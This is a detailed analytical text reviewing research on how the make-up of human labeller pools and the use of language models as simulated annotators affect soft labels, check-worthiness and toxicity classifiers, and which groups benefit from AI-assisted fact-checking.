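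More often, the text gives a partial clue. Suppose 70 per cent of claims that mention housing resemble X, 70 per cent of the others resemble Y, and the model can detect only whether a claim mentions housing. With the representative pool, it learns to score housing claims at 0.42 and the others at 0.48. With the stratified pool, the scores are 0.52 and 0.48. Changing the pool still reverses the order, but the gaps are less than half as wide as those between X and Y.

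Differences between groups of labellers are harder for a model to learn when they depend on local knowledge. A claim about a particular clinic may matter mainly to immigrants because many of them are patients there, but a model can't predict that unless its training data includes enough labelled claims about the clinic. A newspaper could therefore pay a different group of labellers and get almost the same model, even though the groups strongly disagree.

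### How far apart groups are on real claims

TopicMisinfo, the dataset of fact-checked claims that Neumann and colleagues built, is an obvious place to look for group differences over check-worthiness. The team expected men and women to disagree most about claims on abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues, based on a 2020 US election survey that found modest gaps between the sexes. The widest gap they cite was over abortion, where 51 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights.

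In TopicMisinfo, men and women differed over how likely claims on the four divisive topics were to harm some groups more than others, but they differed little on topics such as health and the weather. Neumann and colleagues plot these gaps but don't test whether they could be due to chance. They also compare men and women only on the question about harm, so they don't show whether men and women would choose different claims to fact-check.

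The dataset is too small to settle this. Without the attention checks, its 1,592 ratings fall to 1,252 on 134 claims, or about six from men and three from women per claim. All the ratings came from just 27 workers, of whom about eight would be women if everyone did the same amount of work. Suppose people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point on the six-point scale. The typical chance gap between eight women and 19 men is then

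√(1/8 + 1/19) = 0.42 points

Asking the same 27 people about more claims would not reduce this error, since a strict labeller would be strict about those claims too. The dataset is even weaker on race, because Black workers supplied only 2 per cent of the ratings.

Political ideology has a clearer effect in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026). The study had 34 American crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the answers depended on the workers' traits. It is 0 if the answers are unrelated to a trait and 1 if the trait determines them completely.

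The largest V was 0.27, for the effect of ideology on whether people called a post speculation. The effect of party on the same label was 0.17, and that of ideology on the conspiracy label was only 0.06. Squaring V gives the share of the variation in answers that a trait explains, so ideology explained only 7 per cent of the variation in the speculation label. But two equally large groups would also produce a V of 0.27 if 63.5 per cent of one and 36.5 per cent of the other said yes, and a majority vote would then give opposite answers in the two groups.

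The study had only three Republicans and one person who identified as very conservative, so the figure for very conservative workers reflects one person's habits. Its significance tests also treat about 3,000 answers as independent, although each worker gave roughly 88 of them. But the study may understate disagreement, because it pools all the posts and opposite disagreements can cancel out.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos avoid this problem by measuring how divided people are about each comment separately, then comparing real groups with random groups of the same size. They used four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. Ethnicity made a statistically significant difference in three of them, and gender did in two. The kind of difference is less clear, because a positive value in the paper's formula means that a group is more divided internally than a random group would be, but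 the paper interprets it as disagreement with everyone else.

### The dispute over demographics as predictors

Researchers disagree about whether knowing a labeller's age, sex or ethnicity helps a model predict that person's answers, as it should if group differences matter. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts by Orlikowski and colleagues. In 2023 they gave a model separate layers for demographic groups, and in 2025 they trained a language model on descriptions of the labellers. The 2025 model predicted answers better than models given only the text, but the demographic details did not cause the improvement. The winner of the LeWiDi competition also found that demographic details made almost no difference.

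In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets in which people judged whether text was offensive or unsafe. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in people's answers about the same item. Two people from the same group agreed about as often as two people from different groups, with a difference of at most 3.1 percentage points.

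They treat each person's answer as the sum of three parts: what people in general think of the item, the average shift for people with that demographic profile, and everything else about the individual. Suppose a model predicts the average answer of n people. If their individual quirks are independent and have variance σ², the expected squared error is

(model's error about the first two parts) + σ²/n

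Demographics can reduce only the first term. When the model predicts one person's answer, n is 1 and the second term usually dominates. When it predicts the average of many people's answers, individual quirks mostly cancel out and the group difference becomes visible.

Suppose 62 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another equally large group want a claim checked. Group membership then explains about 6 per cent of the variation in answers, and knowing a person's group lets you predict their answer correctly only 62 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected squared error for predictions about the first group.

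| What the model predicts | Without knowing the group | Knowing the group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 0.250 | 0.236 | 6% |
| The average of 25 people's answers | 0.024 | 0.009 | 60% |

The mix of labellers affects a soft label through group averages, so it can matter even when knowing a labeller's group does little to predict that person's answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this by having nine existing language models predict each labeller's answer from the text, with or without the person's demographic profile. When the models also had to reason about the profile, their accuracy in predicting individual answers barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.8 per cent. But their squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for group averages and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the whole population.

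Part of that last improvement may have little to do with knowledge of the groups. A model given only the text may predict the same yes or no for everybody, which makes the average 0 or 1 even when people are split. If it is also given different profiles, it can vary its answers, so the average can fall between 0 and 1. Training on soft labels would solve this problem without any demographic information.

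Xu and colleagues make the best case for using demographics. Their model sends each example through different parts of a network depending on the labeller's demographic profile. On 107,620 comments that 17,172 people had rated for toxicity, it predicted ratings more accurately than the five other models tested in every demographic group. But it did worse than a language model on chatbot safety, where demographics had little connection with the ratings. It also learned each labeller's personal habits and had a different structure from the five models, so its higher accuracy doesn't show how much the demographic information contributed.

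Demographics probably help most when groups differ strongly on the particular judgement. A builder would have to measure whether groups differ that much on check-worthiness.

### Three pools rate the same comments

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct experiment on changing the labellers, reported in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They recruited three pools of American crowd workers aged 18 to 35. Workers in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the control pool as neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments on news articles. A third of the comments mentioned Black people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and the rest mentioned neither.

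Five people from each pool rated each comment's toxicity as −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) or 1 (not toxic). They also judged whether it contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. The table compares the odds that each pool gave a worse rating. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to do so than the other pool.

| Judgement | Control compared with LGBTQ pool | Control compared with African American pool |
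|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

These differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 20 per cent of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 means the control pool would call 19.3 per cent toxic. Even the largest difference would only reduce the share of comments labelled as threats from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

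Goyal and colleagues also compared the pools comment by comment, because pools with similar overall averages can still disagree widely on individual comments. The African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4 per cent of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5 per cent. The control pool's rating was the higher one in about half of these cases.

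#### Could chance produce the gaps?

With only five raters per pool, some gaps of this size would appear even if the pools had identical opinions. Suppose 60 per cent of people in each pool would call a comment not toxic, 10 per cent would be unsure, 25 per cent would call it toxic and 5 per cent very toxic. Two random sets of five raters would differ by at least a point 15 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent would call the comment not toxic and 10 per cent toxic, this would happen only 1 per cent of the time.

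The number of gaps expected by chance therefore depends on how many comments were contentious. Goyal and colleagues do not estimate that number, so the 12 per cent figure could reflect real group differences, sampling error or both.

Sampling error seems to have played a large part. The two comparisons with the control pool found large gaps at almost the same rate for toxicity, and at the same rate for insults (8.5 per cent) and profanity (0.8 per cent). Sharing a control pool would explain some of the similarity, but there is no obvious reason why two groups with different experiences would disagree with that pool equally often.

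The paper's main evidence that identity mattered is that 71 per cent of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 50 per cent of those with no gap. But the researchers chose the comments so that about two-thirds mentioned Black or LGBTQ people. The comments with large gaps were only slightly more likely to mention an identity than the dataset as a whole. Labellers within every pool may also disagree more about comments that mention identity, which would produce more gaps by chance.

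Chance alone could produce some of the striking individual examples. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the five LGBTQ raters did. But the researchers picked their examples from the 100 comments with some of the widest gaps. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in either pool would call any given comment toxic in a tenth of the 25,500 comments. Chance would then produce about 17 comments that at least four control raters and no LGBTQ raters called toxic.

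The ratings are public, so anyone could test this properly. They could randomly split each comment's ten ratings from the two pools into two sets of five, then count the comments where the two averages differ by at least a point. Repeating this many times would show how many such gaps to expect by chance. If the real data had many more, that would be evidence that the groups disagree.

#### Three models and three test sets

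Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate model on each pool's ratings. All three started from BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The models learned from soft labels, in this case the share of a comment's five raters who called it toxic or very toxic.

The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Perspective is Google's toxicity classifier, which was trained on far more data.

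| Model | Synthetic comments | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

Of the three new models, the one trained on LGBTQ raters' answers did best on the first two test sets and worst on the third. The researchers report only one result for each model on each test set, so some of these differences could come from randomness in training.

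The scores also depend on whose labels count as correct in the test sets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the raters who labelled HateCheck and Civil Comments were not chosen by identity. The LGBTQ model may have scored lower on Civil Comments because it learned LGBTQ raters' opinions and so matched the general raters less well, or it may just be a worse model. The AUC can't show which explanation is right.

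A better experiment would hold out comments that all three pools had rated and test every model against every pool's answers. If the LGBTQ model was the best at predicting LGBTQ raters' answers and the control model was the best at predicting control raters' answers, the models would have learned different opinions from their pools. If one model was the best at predicting all three pools' answers, it would just be the better model overall.

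The paper concludes that a model trained on a small dataset from an identity-based pool can beat one trained on a larger general dataset. But both the LGBTQ model and the control model beat Perspective on HateCheck, so the make-up of the pool can't explain most of the LGBTQ model's advantage.

A test of particular identity words gives clearer evidence that the models differ. It measured how well each model ranked toxic comments without an identity word above harmless comments that contained one. The control model did relatively badly when the word was "gay", "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim". The LGBTQ model did better than the control on all four words, though only slightly on "gay". The African American model did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". These words indicate whom a comment is about, so the classifier can use them to learn how the pools differ.

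### Tuning language models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied who labelled the data for models that write text. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate an AI model's responses to questions and remarks about gender. Each person rated five responses for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale.

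Men's odds of giving a response a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's, so if 30 per cent of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26 per cent of men would. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 per cent higher than White participants', and conservatives' were 27 per cent higher than liberals'.

The researchers used these ratings to tune seven language models with direct preference optimisation, a method that shifts a model towards responses people rated highly and away from those they rated poorly. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, so the amount of data shouldn't explain the results. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, then scored the tuned models' responses.

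On a scale from 0 to 1, models tuned on women's ratings produced responses that were 0.035 less toxic on average than those from models tuned on men's ratings. Responses scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness when models were tuned on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and 0.046 higher when they were tuned on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference in toxicity between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings.

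These results have the same weakness as the AUCs, because GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to one group's than another's. Black participants were more likely to see the original responses as emotionally aware, so they might also rate a model tuned on their own ratings higher than GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers found 85 per cent agreement between its scores and those of two human experts on 50 responses. That is reasonable evidence that it followed the experts' standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was neutral between groups. Showing each group the outputs of both models would be a better test.

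#### Scales and aggregation

Ali and colleagues also changed how they used the toxicity ratings while keeping all the participants. The table shows how much each version changed toxicity compared with the original models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, on five points | −0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating except "neutral", merged into two points | −0.198 |
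| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The paper emphasises that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority vote did. However, it does not say that the researchers equalised the amount of training data in this comparison, as they did when comparing groups. The 1,761 responses had 5,475 toxicity ratings, so keeping every rating provides about three times as many judgements to learn from as reducing each response to one answer. People disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the responses, so the version that required full agreement would have had only about 260 responses left. Its poor result may be due more to the lack of data than to the use of consensus.

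Averaging and majority vote can be compared more fairly, because each gives one rating per response. Averaging reduced toxicity 45 per cent more than majority vote did, and did almost as well as keeping every rating. This result fits the proof that averaging loses nothing useful to a model with a single score, although the proof doesn't cover this training method.

Ties also put majority vote at a disadvantage. On average, about three people rated each response on a five-point scale, so they could easily give three different answers. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. Three yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, so the newspaper shouldn't expect the same 45 per cent advantage from averaging its labels.

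The comparison of scales has a different problem, because participants always answered on a five-point scale and the researchers merged their answers afterwards. The results show that discarding detail made the tuning less effective, but not what would have happened if people had answered yes or no. The two-point version also had less data because it dropped every neutral rating.

### Finding out whether the pool matters

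The newspaper could run a pilot before deciding whether to pay for a stratified pool. Suppose it asks ten immigrants and ten other residents about each of 100 claims, which takes 2,000 labels that it can later reuse for training. The raw gaps between the groups will exaggerate their disagreement, because each group's share includes sampling error. If a and b are the shares of the two groups who say yes to a claim, the newspaper can correct for this:

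corrected squared gap = (a − b)² − a(1 − a)/9 − b(1 − b)/9

The 9 is one less than the number of labellers from each group. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other say yes, the squared gap is 0.09 and the correction is 0.05. That leaves 0.04, or a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The result for a single claim is very unreliable and can be negative, but the average over 100 claims gives a reasonable idea of how far apart the groups are. The newspaper should spread the work among as many residents as it can, because the strictness of ten unusually strict immigrants could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

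It could then use the mixture formula to rank the claims with each pool's weights and count how many of the top ten change. Some will change because of sampling error, so it should repeat the count after randomly shuffling the labellers between the two groups. If the real groups produce no more changes than the shuffled ones, the pilot gives no reason to pay extra for a stratified pool.

If the real groups produce many more changes, the newspaper should train one model on each group's labels and test both on new claims that both groups have labelled. The immigrants' model should predict immigrants' answers better than the other model. If it doesn't, the models may need more training claims or information that isn't in the text, such as which clinics immigrants use. Until the models have what they need, a stratified pool would cost more without giving immigrants much more influence over what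 the newspaper checks.

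## Language models as substitutes for human labellers

The newspaper's pilot needs 2,000 answers from residents, and a language model could supply that many in minutes for very little money. Some builders ask the model for its own label. Others tell it to answer as a member of a group, such as a woman or an immigrant, a method researchers call demographic prompting.

For a prescriptive question, a model's label only has to be correct. To replace a pool of labellers on a question of opinion, the model also has to reproduce their average answer, the spread of their answers and the differences between groups.

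A representative pool of human labellers gives the passport claim a mean of 0.26. A model's single answer is either yes or no, and asking it a hundred times may produce the same answer each time. The builder therefore needs either answers that vary as people's do or the probability that the model assigns to each answer.

A model can also get the mean right while missing differences between groups. If the correct figures were 0.8 for immigrants and 0.2 for other residents, but the model gave 0.26 for both, its mean would be correct for a representative pool. For a stratified pool, its mean would still be 0.26, when the correct figure is 0.5.

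On a graded scale, a model's ratings can have the right mean but the wrong spread. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Both groups averaged 0.375. The men all chose the second-lowest or middle point, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest.

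### GPT-3.5 on the TopicMisinfo claims

In 2024, Neumann and colleagues used TopicMisinfo to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked it whether a claim could harm some groups more than others, the same question their crowd workers had answered. In some prompts they told the model to answer as a man or a woman, and in others they didn't mention gender.

The researchers tried two wordings of the gendered prompt. One mentioned the gender only at the start, and the other repeated it just before the rating. They then measured how far the model's gap between men and women exceeded the crowd workers' gap, with 0 meaning no exaggeration.

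The first wording exaggerated the gap on nine of ten topics. The score was 0.56 for abortion and 0.72 for health and science, where the team had expected men and women to agree. The second wording exaggerated it on eight topics, but usually by less, with scores of 0.24 for abortion and 0.34 for health and science. The researchers point out that finding the better wording requires human ratings, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

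When the prompt didn't mention gender, the model's answers about abortion were much closer to men's than to women's. The average squared distance, on standardised ratings, was 0.86 from men and 2.16 from women with one wording of the prompt, and 0.57 and 1.69 with the other. The model was also significantly closer to men on illegal immigration with one wording and on US politics with the other. There was no significant difference on claims about Black Americans or LGBTQ issues. The human ratings came from only 27 workers.

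### Three checks that need little or no human data

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, proposed three checks that a builder can run before paying for a human survey:

1. Ask the model for a man's rating, a woman's rating and a neutral or average one. The neutral rating should lie between the other two.
2. Put the same prompts to successive versions of the model. The average ratings should stay about the same.
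3. Choose some claims on which the groups ought to agree and others on which they ought to differ. The model's answers should follow that pattern.

For the first check, they calculate the weight q that the neutral rating seems to give to men:

q = (neutral − women) ÷ (men − women)

If the model rates a claim 5 when answering as a woman, 3 as a man and 4.5 neutrally, then q, the implied share of men, is 0.25, which is possible. If the neutral rating is 5.5, q is −0.25. No mixture of men and women could produce an average of 5.5, so at least one of the three ratings must be wrong.

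The team tested four models with four neutral prompts on the four divisive topics, which makes 64 combinations. Only 13 passed: six of Llama 3's 16, four of GPT-3.5's, three of Titan's and none of Mistral's. Some of the failures may be small in practice. If a model's average rating is 4.1 when prompted to answer as a woman, 4.0 as a man and 4.3 with a neutral prompt, q is −2, although the neutral rating is only 0.2 points outside the range between the other two.

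The second check compared three versions of GPT-3.5, from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. Between the first version and the last, the ratings it gave as a man on claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points on the six-point scale, while those it gave as a woman rose by 0.50. On illegal immigration, its ratings as a woman fell by 1.05 points and its ratings as a man rose by 0.39. A newspaper that relabelled its claims after such an update could mistake the change for a shift in public opinion. Using the same version each time avoids this for as long as the provider offers that version.

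For the third check, the team expected no gap between men's and women's ratings of obvious statements such as "A circle is round", but a significant gap on abortion. The table shows the gaps in rating points.

| Model | Obvious statements | Abortion | Expectation it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.25 | 2.09 | abortion only |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.20 | 1.09 | abortion only |
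| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.38 | 1.27 | abortion only |
| Titan | 0.19 | 0.30 | abortion only |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | obvious statements only |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 | obvious statements only |
| Mistral | 0.02 | 0.26 | obvious statements only |

No model met both expectations. The paper's comparison implies that the crowd workers' gap on abortion was about 0.95 points, which the first version of GPT-3.5 more than doubled and GPT-4 almost erased. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the newer models' answers may reflect an implicit refusal to show disagreement between the sexes. The models that failed on obvious statements also tended to exaggerate gaps on other uncontroversial topics, which suggests that a few easy test claims can reveal a wider problem.

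A model could pass all three checks and still give inaccurate answers. It would pass the first two if it gave every claim the same rating, no matter whom it was asked to answer as.

### Whom models resemble by default

All those models are now old. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 newer ones from five families, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. The researchers compared them with 971 people who had rated 7,210 short texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy.

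They took the probabilities that each model gave to the five possible ratings and compared them with the ratings from each demographic group. Their score is the Wasserstein distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. A difference of 0.01 in this score is equivalent to moving 4 per cent of the probability by one point on the rating scale.

With no profile in the prompt, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White people's ratings better than Black or Asian people's. The average gap between how well they matched White and Black people was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Every model came closest to people with a college degree, and the gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Groups with fewer ratings per text have noisier averages, which makes them harder to match. Allowing for this shrank the gaps, but the order of the groups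 stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base ones.

The instruction-tuned models also put most of their probability on one or two ratings. On a measure where 0 means certainty and 1 means equal probability for every rating, they averaged 0.27, compared with 0.92 for base models. Using the instruction-tuned models' probabilities as soft labels would risk the same false certainty that majority votes produce.

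Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for resemblance less directly. They collected the cases where a model gave a label that no human had given, and built a profile from the model's uncertainty in those cases to compare with each labeller's. They tested four small models on four datasets about abusive content. The larger models were more confident in these cases than the smaller ones, so a builder can't rely on low confidence to catch such labels.

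When the researchers built the profiles from three of the datasets and compared them with labellers from the fourth, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar group and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania the most similar. About 21 per cent of these men were among the quarter of labellers closest to the models, compared with about 29 per cent of the women. With 169 men, chance alone would typically move their share by about 3 percentage points. When they built the profiles from the fourth dataset itself, the pattern varied from model to model. These results are much weaker evidence of bias than a direct comparison of ratings would be.

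### Whom a demographic profile helps and hurts

Language models may resemble some groups more than others by default. Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether they could correct this by adding one or two details about a person to the prompt, such as "woman" or "Black woman". The details brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the group named. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five.

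Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as someone with a given demographic profile had an average effect close to zero, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. The profiles improved the match with ratings from White people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women.

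The next table shows why, using offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The two columns would match if the profiles worked.

| Group | Difference between the group's average and everyone's | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White people | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian people | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
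| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black people and produced one for women that did not exist. Asian people gave below-average politeness ratings, but giving the models an Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

Profiles still brought the models' politeness ratings closer to people's, but mostly because they raised ratings that were too low, rather than because they captured differences between groups. Without a profile, the models' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference. A builder could get much of the same benefit by comparing the model with a small human sample and raising all its ratings.

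Larger models are not an obvious remedy, because size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.02 across all 23 models). Among the instruction-tuned models, size was strongly correlated with how well they matched people in general (0.85). The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether today's strongest commercial models do better.

#### Why more details can lower agreement

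A fuller description of a person should in principle make their answers easier to predict. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the five to nine personal details recorded in each of five datasets, using five small open models. They measured agreement with people's labels by kappa, or by accuracy for emotions.

Agreement was usually highest when the prompt included no details about the labeller or only one to three, and it was never highest with the full set. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included the labeller's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no details, and adding race alone lowered one model's kappa from 0.244 to 0.101.

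Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers made the comparison. They reported the best result for each number of details, and eight details can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight. The best of 56 noisy results will tend to beat a single result even if the extra details do no harm. This can't explain cases where one added detail sharply reduced agreement.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested what in the human data predicts which details help in a prompt. How strongly a detail affected people's labels did not predict whether it helped, since none of 25 correlations was significant. They argue that a detail is more useful when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways, as racial groups did for toxicity. When judging sentiment, men and women reacted to words in opposite ways, and prompts that mentioned gender mostly failed on that task.

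This explanation is incomplete. Each prompt names one subgroup, so a model that knew how women and men differ would benefit most from being told the subgroup when the two reacted in opposite ways. The failure suggests that the models lack that knowledge. Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest a simpler reason, that each added detail can introduce its own stereotype and move the rating further from what people said.

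### A model as the second reader

Ocampo and colleagues gave a model a more limited job when they labelled the 1,615 claims in WSF-ARG+, their dataset from a white supremacist forum. Their question was prescriptive, with expert labellers, strict guidelines and one final label per claim. They divided the work as follows:

1. One expert labels every claim as non-factual, unimportant or check-worthy.
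2. The model labels every claim three times, and its most frequent answer counts as its label.
3. If the expert and the model agree, their label is final.
4. If they disagree, or the model gives three different answers, a second expert decides. This expert sees both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and can reject both.

The team tried 12 open models, with and without examples in the prompt, and chose OLMo 2 32B because it agreed with the first expert most often. The second expert had to decide 754 claims, or 47 per cent, and sided with the first expert on 589 of them, with the model on 138 and with neither on 27.

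For comparison, three experts labelled every claim and a fourth settled the 73 on which all three differed. This took 4,918 human labels, while the version with the model took 2,369, or 52 per cent fewer. The two sets of final labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80 for the three categories and 0.815 for the two-way distinction between check-worthy and not.

That agreement is largely due to the first expert, whose labels the team used in both versions. In the version with the model, the final label matched the first expert's on 1,450 of the 1,615 claims, or 90 per cent. The model's labels matched the final ones on only 62 per cent, so it could not have labelled the claims alone. The team used it to choose claims for a second look. A fairer test of that use would be to have the second expert review 754 claims chosen at random, then compare the results.

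The researchers themselves caution that models may not be suitable replacements for labellers with more varied backgrounds.

### The case for substitution, and the objection from participation

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI in research and product development. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, eight aimed for more diverse data and six aimed to protect people from harm. One included an estimate that a model's labels cost a thirtieth as much as crowd workers'. At that price, the newspaper's budget for 7,500 human labels would buy 225,000 from a model.

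Those savings are most useful when the question has a right answer. For a descriptive question, extra labels from the same model give a more precise measure of that model's answers, but don't make them less like one group's. A stronger reason to use a model is that, if it can sort most abusive posts, nobody has to read thousands of them. It also seems sensible for the newspaper to try out a question on a model before paying residents to answer it, provided it discards the model's answers.

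Consistency is another advantage of models. They don't get tired, and a builder can fix a model's version and settings so that it gives nearly the same answer every time. This advantage is limited, because a model can be consistently wrong. Ocampo and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt generally made models' labels more stable, but on claims from hateful messages it cut OLMo's agreement with the first expert from 59 to 51 per cent.

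Agnew and colleagues object that substituting models for people undermines the reasons for involving people, which are to represent their interests, to include them and give them power in the development of the technology, and to give researchers the understanding that comes from dealing with them. Better predictions would not fully answer this objection, because even if a model predicted every immigrant's answer correctly, immigrants would have had no chance to refuse, to say that the question missed the point or to mention a rumour that the newspaper had never heard of.

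Ordinary labelling often gives people little of this either. A crowd worker who clicks yes or no on a hundred claims can't rewrite the question and may never learn what the labels are for. So the objection is strongest when the builder chose the pool to give a community a say, as with a stratified pool or a pool of people at risk. Simulated immigrants can't give real immigrants a say, however accurate the simulation is. The objection is weakest when the labels follow a detailed rule, because residents have their influence by helping to write the rule, and a model that applies it correctly doesn't reduce that influence.

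## Who benefits when the scores decide what gets checked

Giving immigrants more say in the labels helps them only if the newspaper then checks more of the claims that could mislead or endanger them. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (Neumann and Wolczynski, 2023) used a simulated social network called TACIT (Topic-Aware, Community-Impacted Twitter) to model the whole process, from the choice of labellers to the false claims that people stop seeing. The results suggest that the way fact-checkers use the scores affects how evenly people benefit. The comparison of labeller pools is harder to trust, because the published labelling rule contradicts the results.

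### How the simulation works

The network consists of real Twitter accounts and the links between them, but the opinions and posts are invented. An algorithm grouped accounts that tend to follow each other, and the researchers used three of these communities: a majority with about 75 per cent of the accounts, a minority, and a small community of experts. One of the two topics matters more to the majority and the other matters more to the minority, while the experts care equally about both. The researchers suggest imagining US labour law, with citizens as the majority, immigrant workers as the minority and lawyers as the experts.

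Each account has two numbers between 0 and 1 for each topic. "Belief" measures how misinformed the account is, so a low value means the account is well informed. "Impactedness", or impact for short, measures how much the topic matters to the account. The majority and the minority start out equally misinformed about both topics, and the experts start out well informed.

The simulation then runs as follows:

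1. Accounts post claims that are true, false or neither. They post more about topics that matter to them, and misinformed accounts post more falsehoods. Some accounts are bots, which post falsehoods at a higher rate than anyone else.
2. Followers read some of the posts they receive. A false claim raises a reader's belief and a true one lowers it. The change is larger if the topic matters to the reader, and it shrinks with each further post on the same topic.
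3. Readers repost some of what they read, especially if the original poster has many followers or the claim fits what they already believe.
4. Halfway through, the researchers pick some claims as training data, and a sample of accounts labels each one yes or no. The target is the share of yeses.
5. A boosted-tree regressor, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, learns to predict that share. Another learns to predict how many accounts will read each post of the claim. The final score is the two predictions multiplied together.
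6. At every later step, fact-checkers take a fixed number of claims with high scores. Any claim they find to be false disappears, and nobody can post or read it again.

Neumann and Wolczynski tuned the simulation until false claims spread further than true ones in much the same way as on the real Twitter.

To measure the benefit, they calculated how each account's beliefs changed in the second half of the run, giving more weight to topics that matter to it. Suppose an account has impacts of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two topics, and its beliefs fall by 0.05 and 0.01. The weighted change is

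0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × (−0.01) = −0.042

The effect of fact-checking is this figure minus the change in a matching run without checks. If the account's weighted belief would otherwise have risen by 0.01, the effect is −0.052. A negative effect means fact-checking left the account better informed.

### Results for each choice

The researchers tried every combination of two ways to pick the training claims, three labeller pools and two ways to use the scores. They repeated the experiment ten times, each with a random 15 per cent of the accounts. The table gives the average effect of each option over all the combinations that included it. The ratio is the majority's effect divided by the minority's, so 1 means equal benefit.

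| Choice | Option | Whole network | Majority | Minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training claims | most widely spread overall | −0.021 | −0.024 | −0.018 | 1.33 |
| | most widely spread in each community | −0.034 | −0.041 | −0.022 | 1.86 |
| Labellers | representative pool | −0.015 | −0.017 | −0.010 | 1.70 |
| | stratified pool | −0.026 | −0.031 | −0.017 | 1.82 |
| | knowledgeable pool | −0.041 | −0.048 | −0.032 | 1.50 |
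| Claims to check | top scores overall | −0.030 | −0.035 | −0.018 | 1.94 |
| | top scores in each topic | −0.025 | −0.029 | −0.022 | 1.32 |

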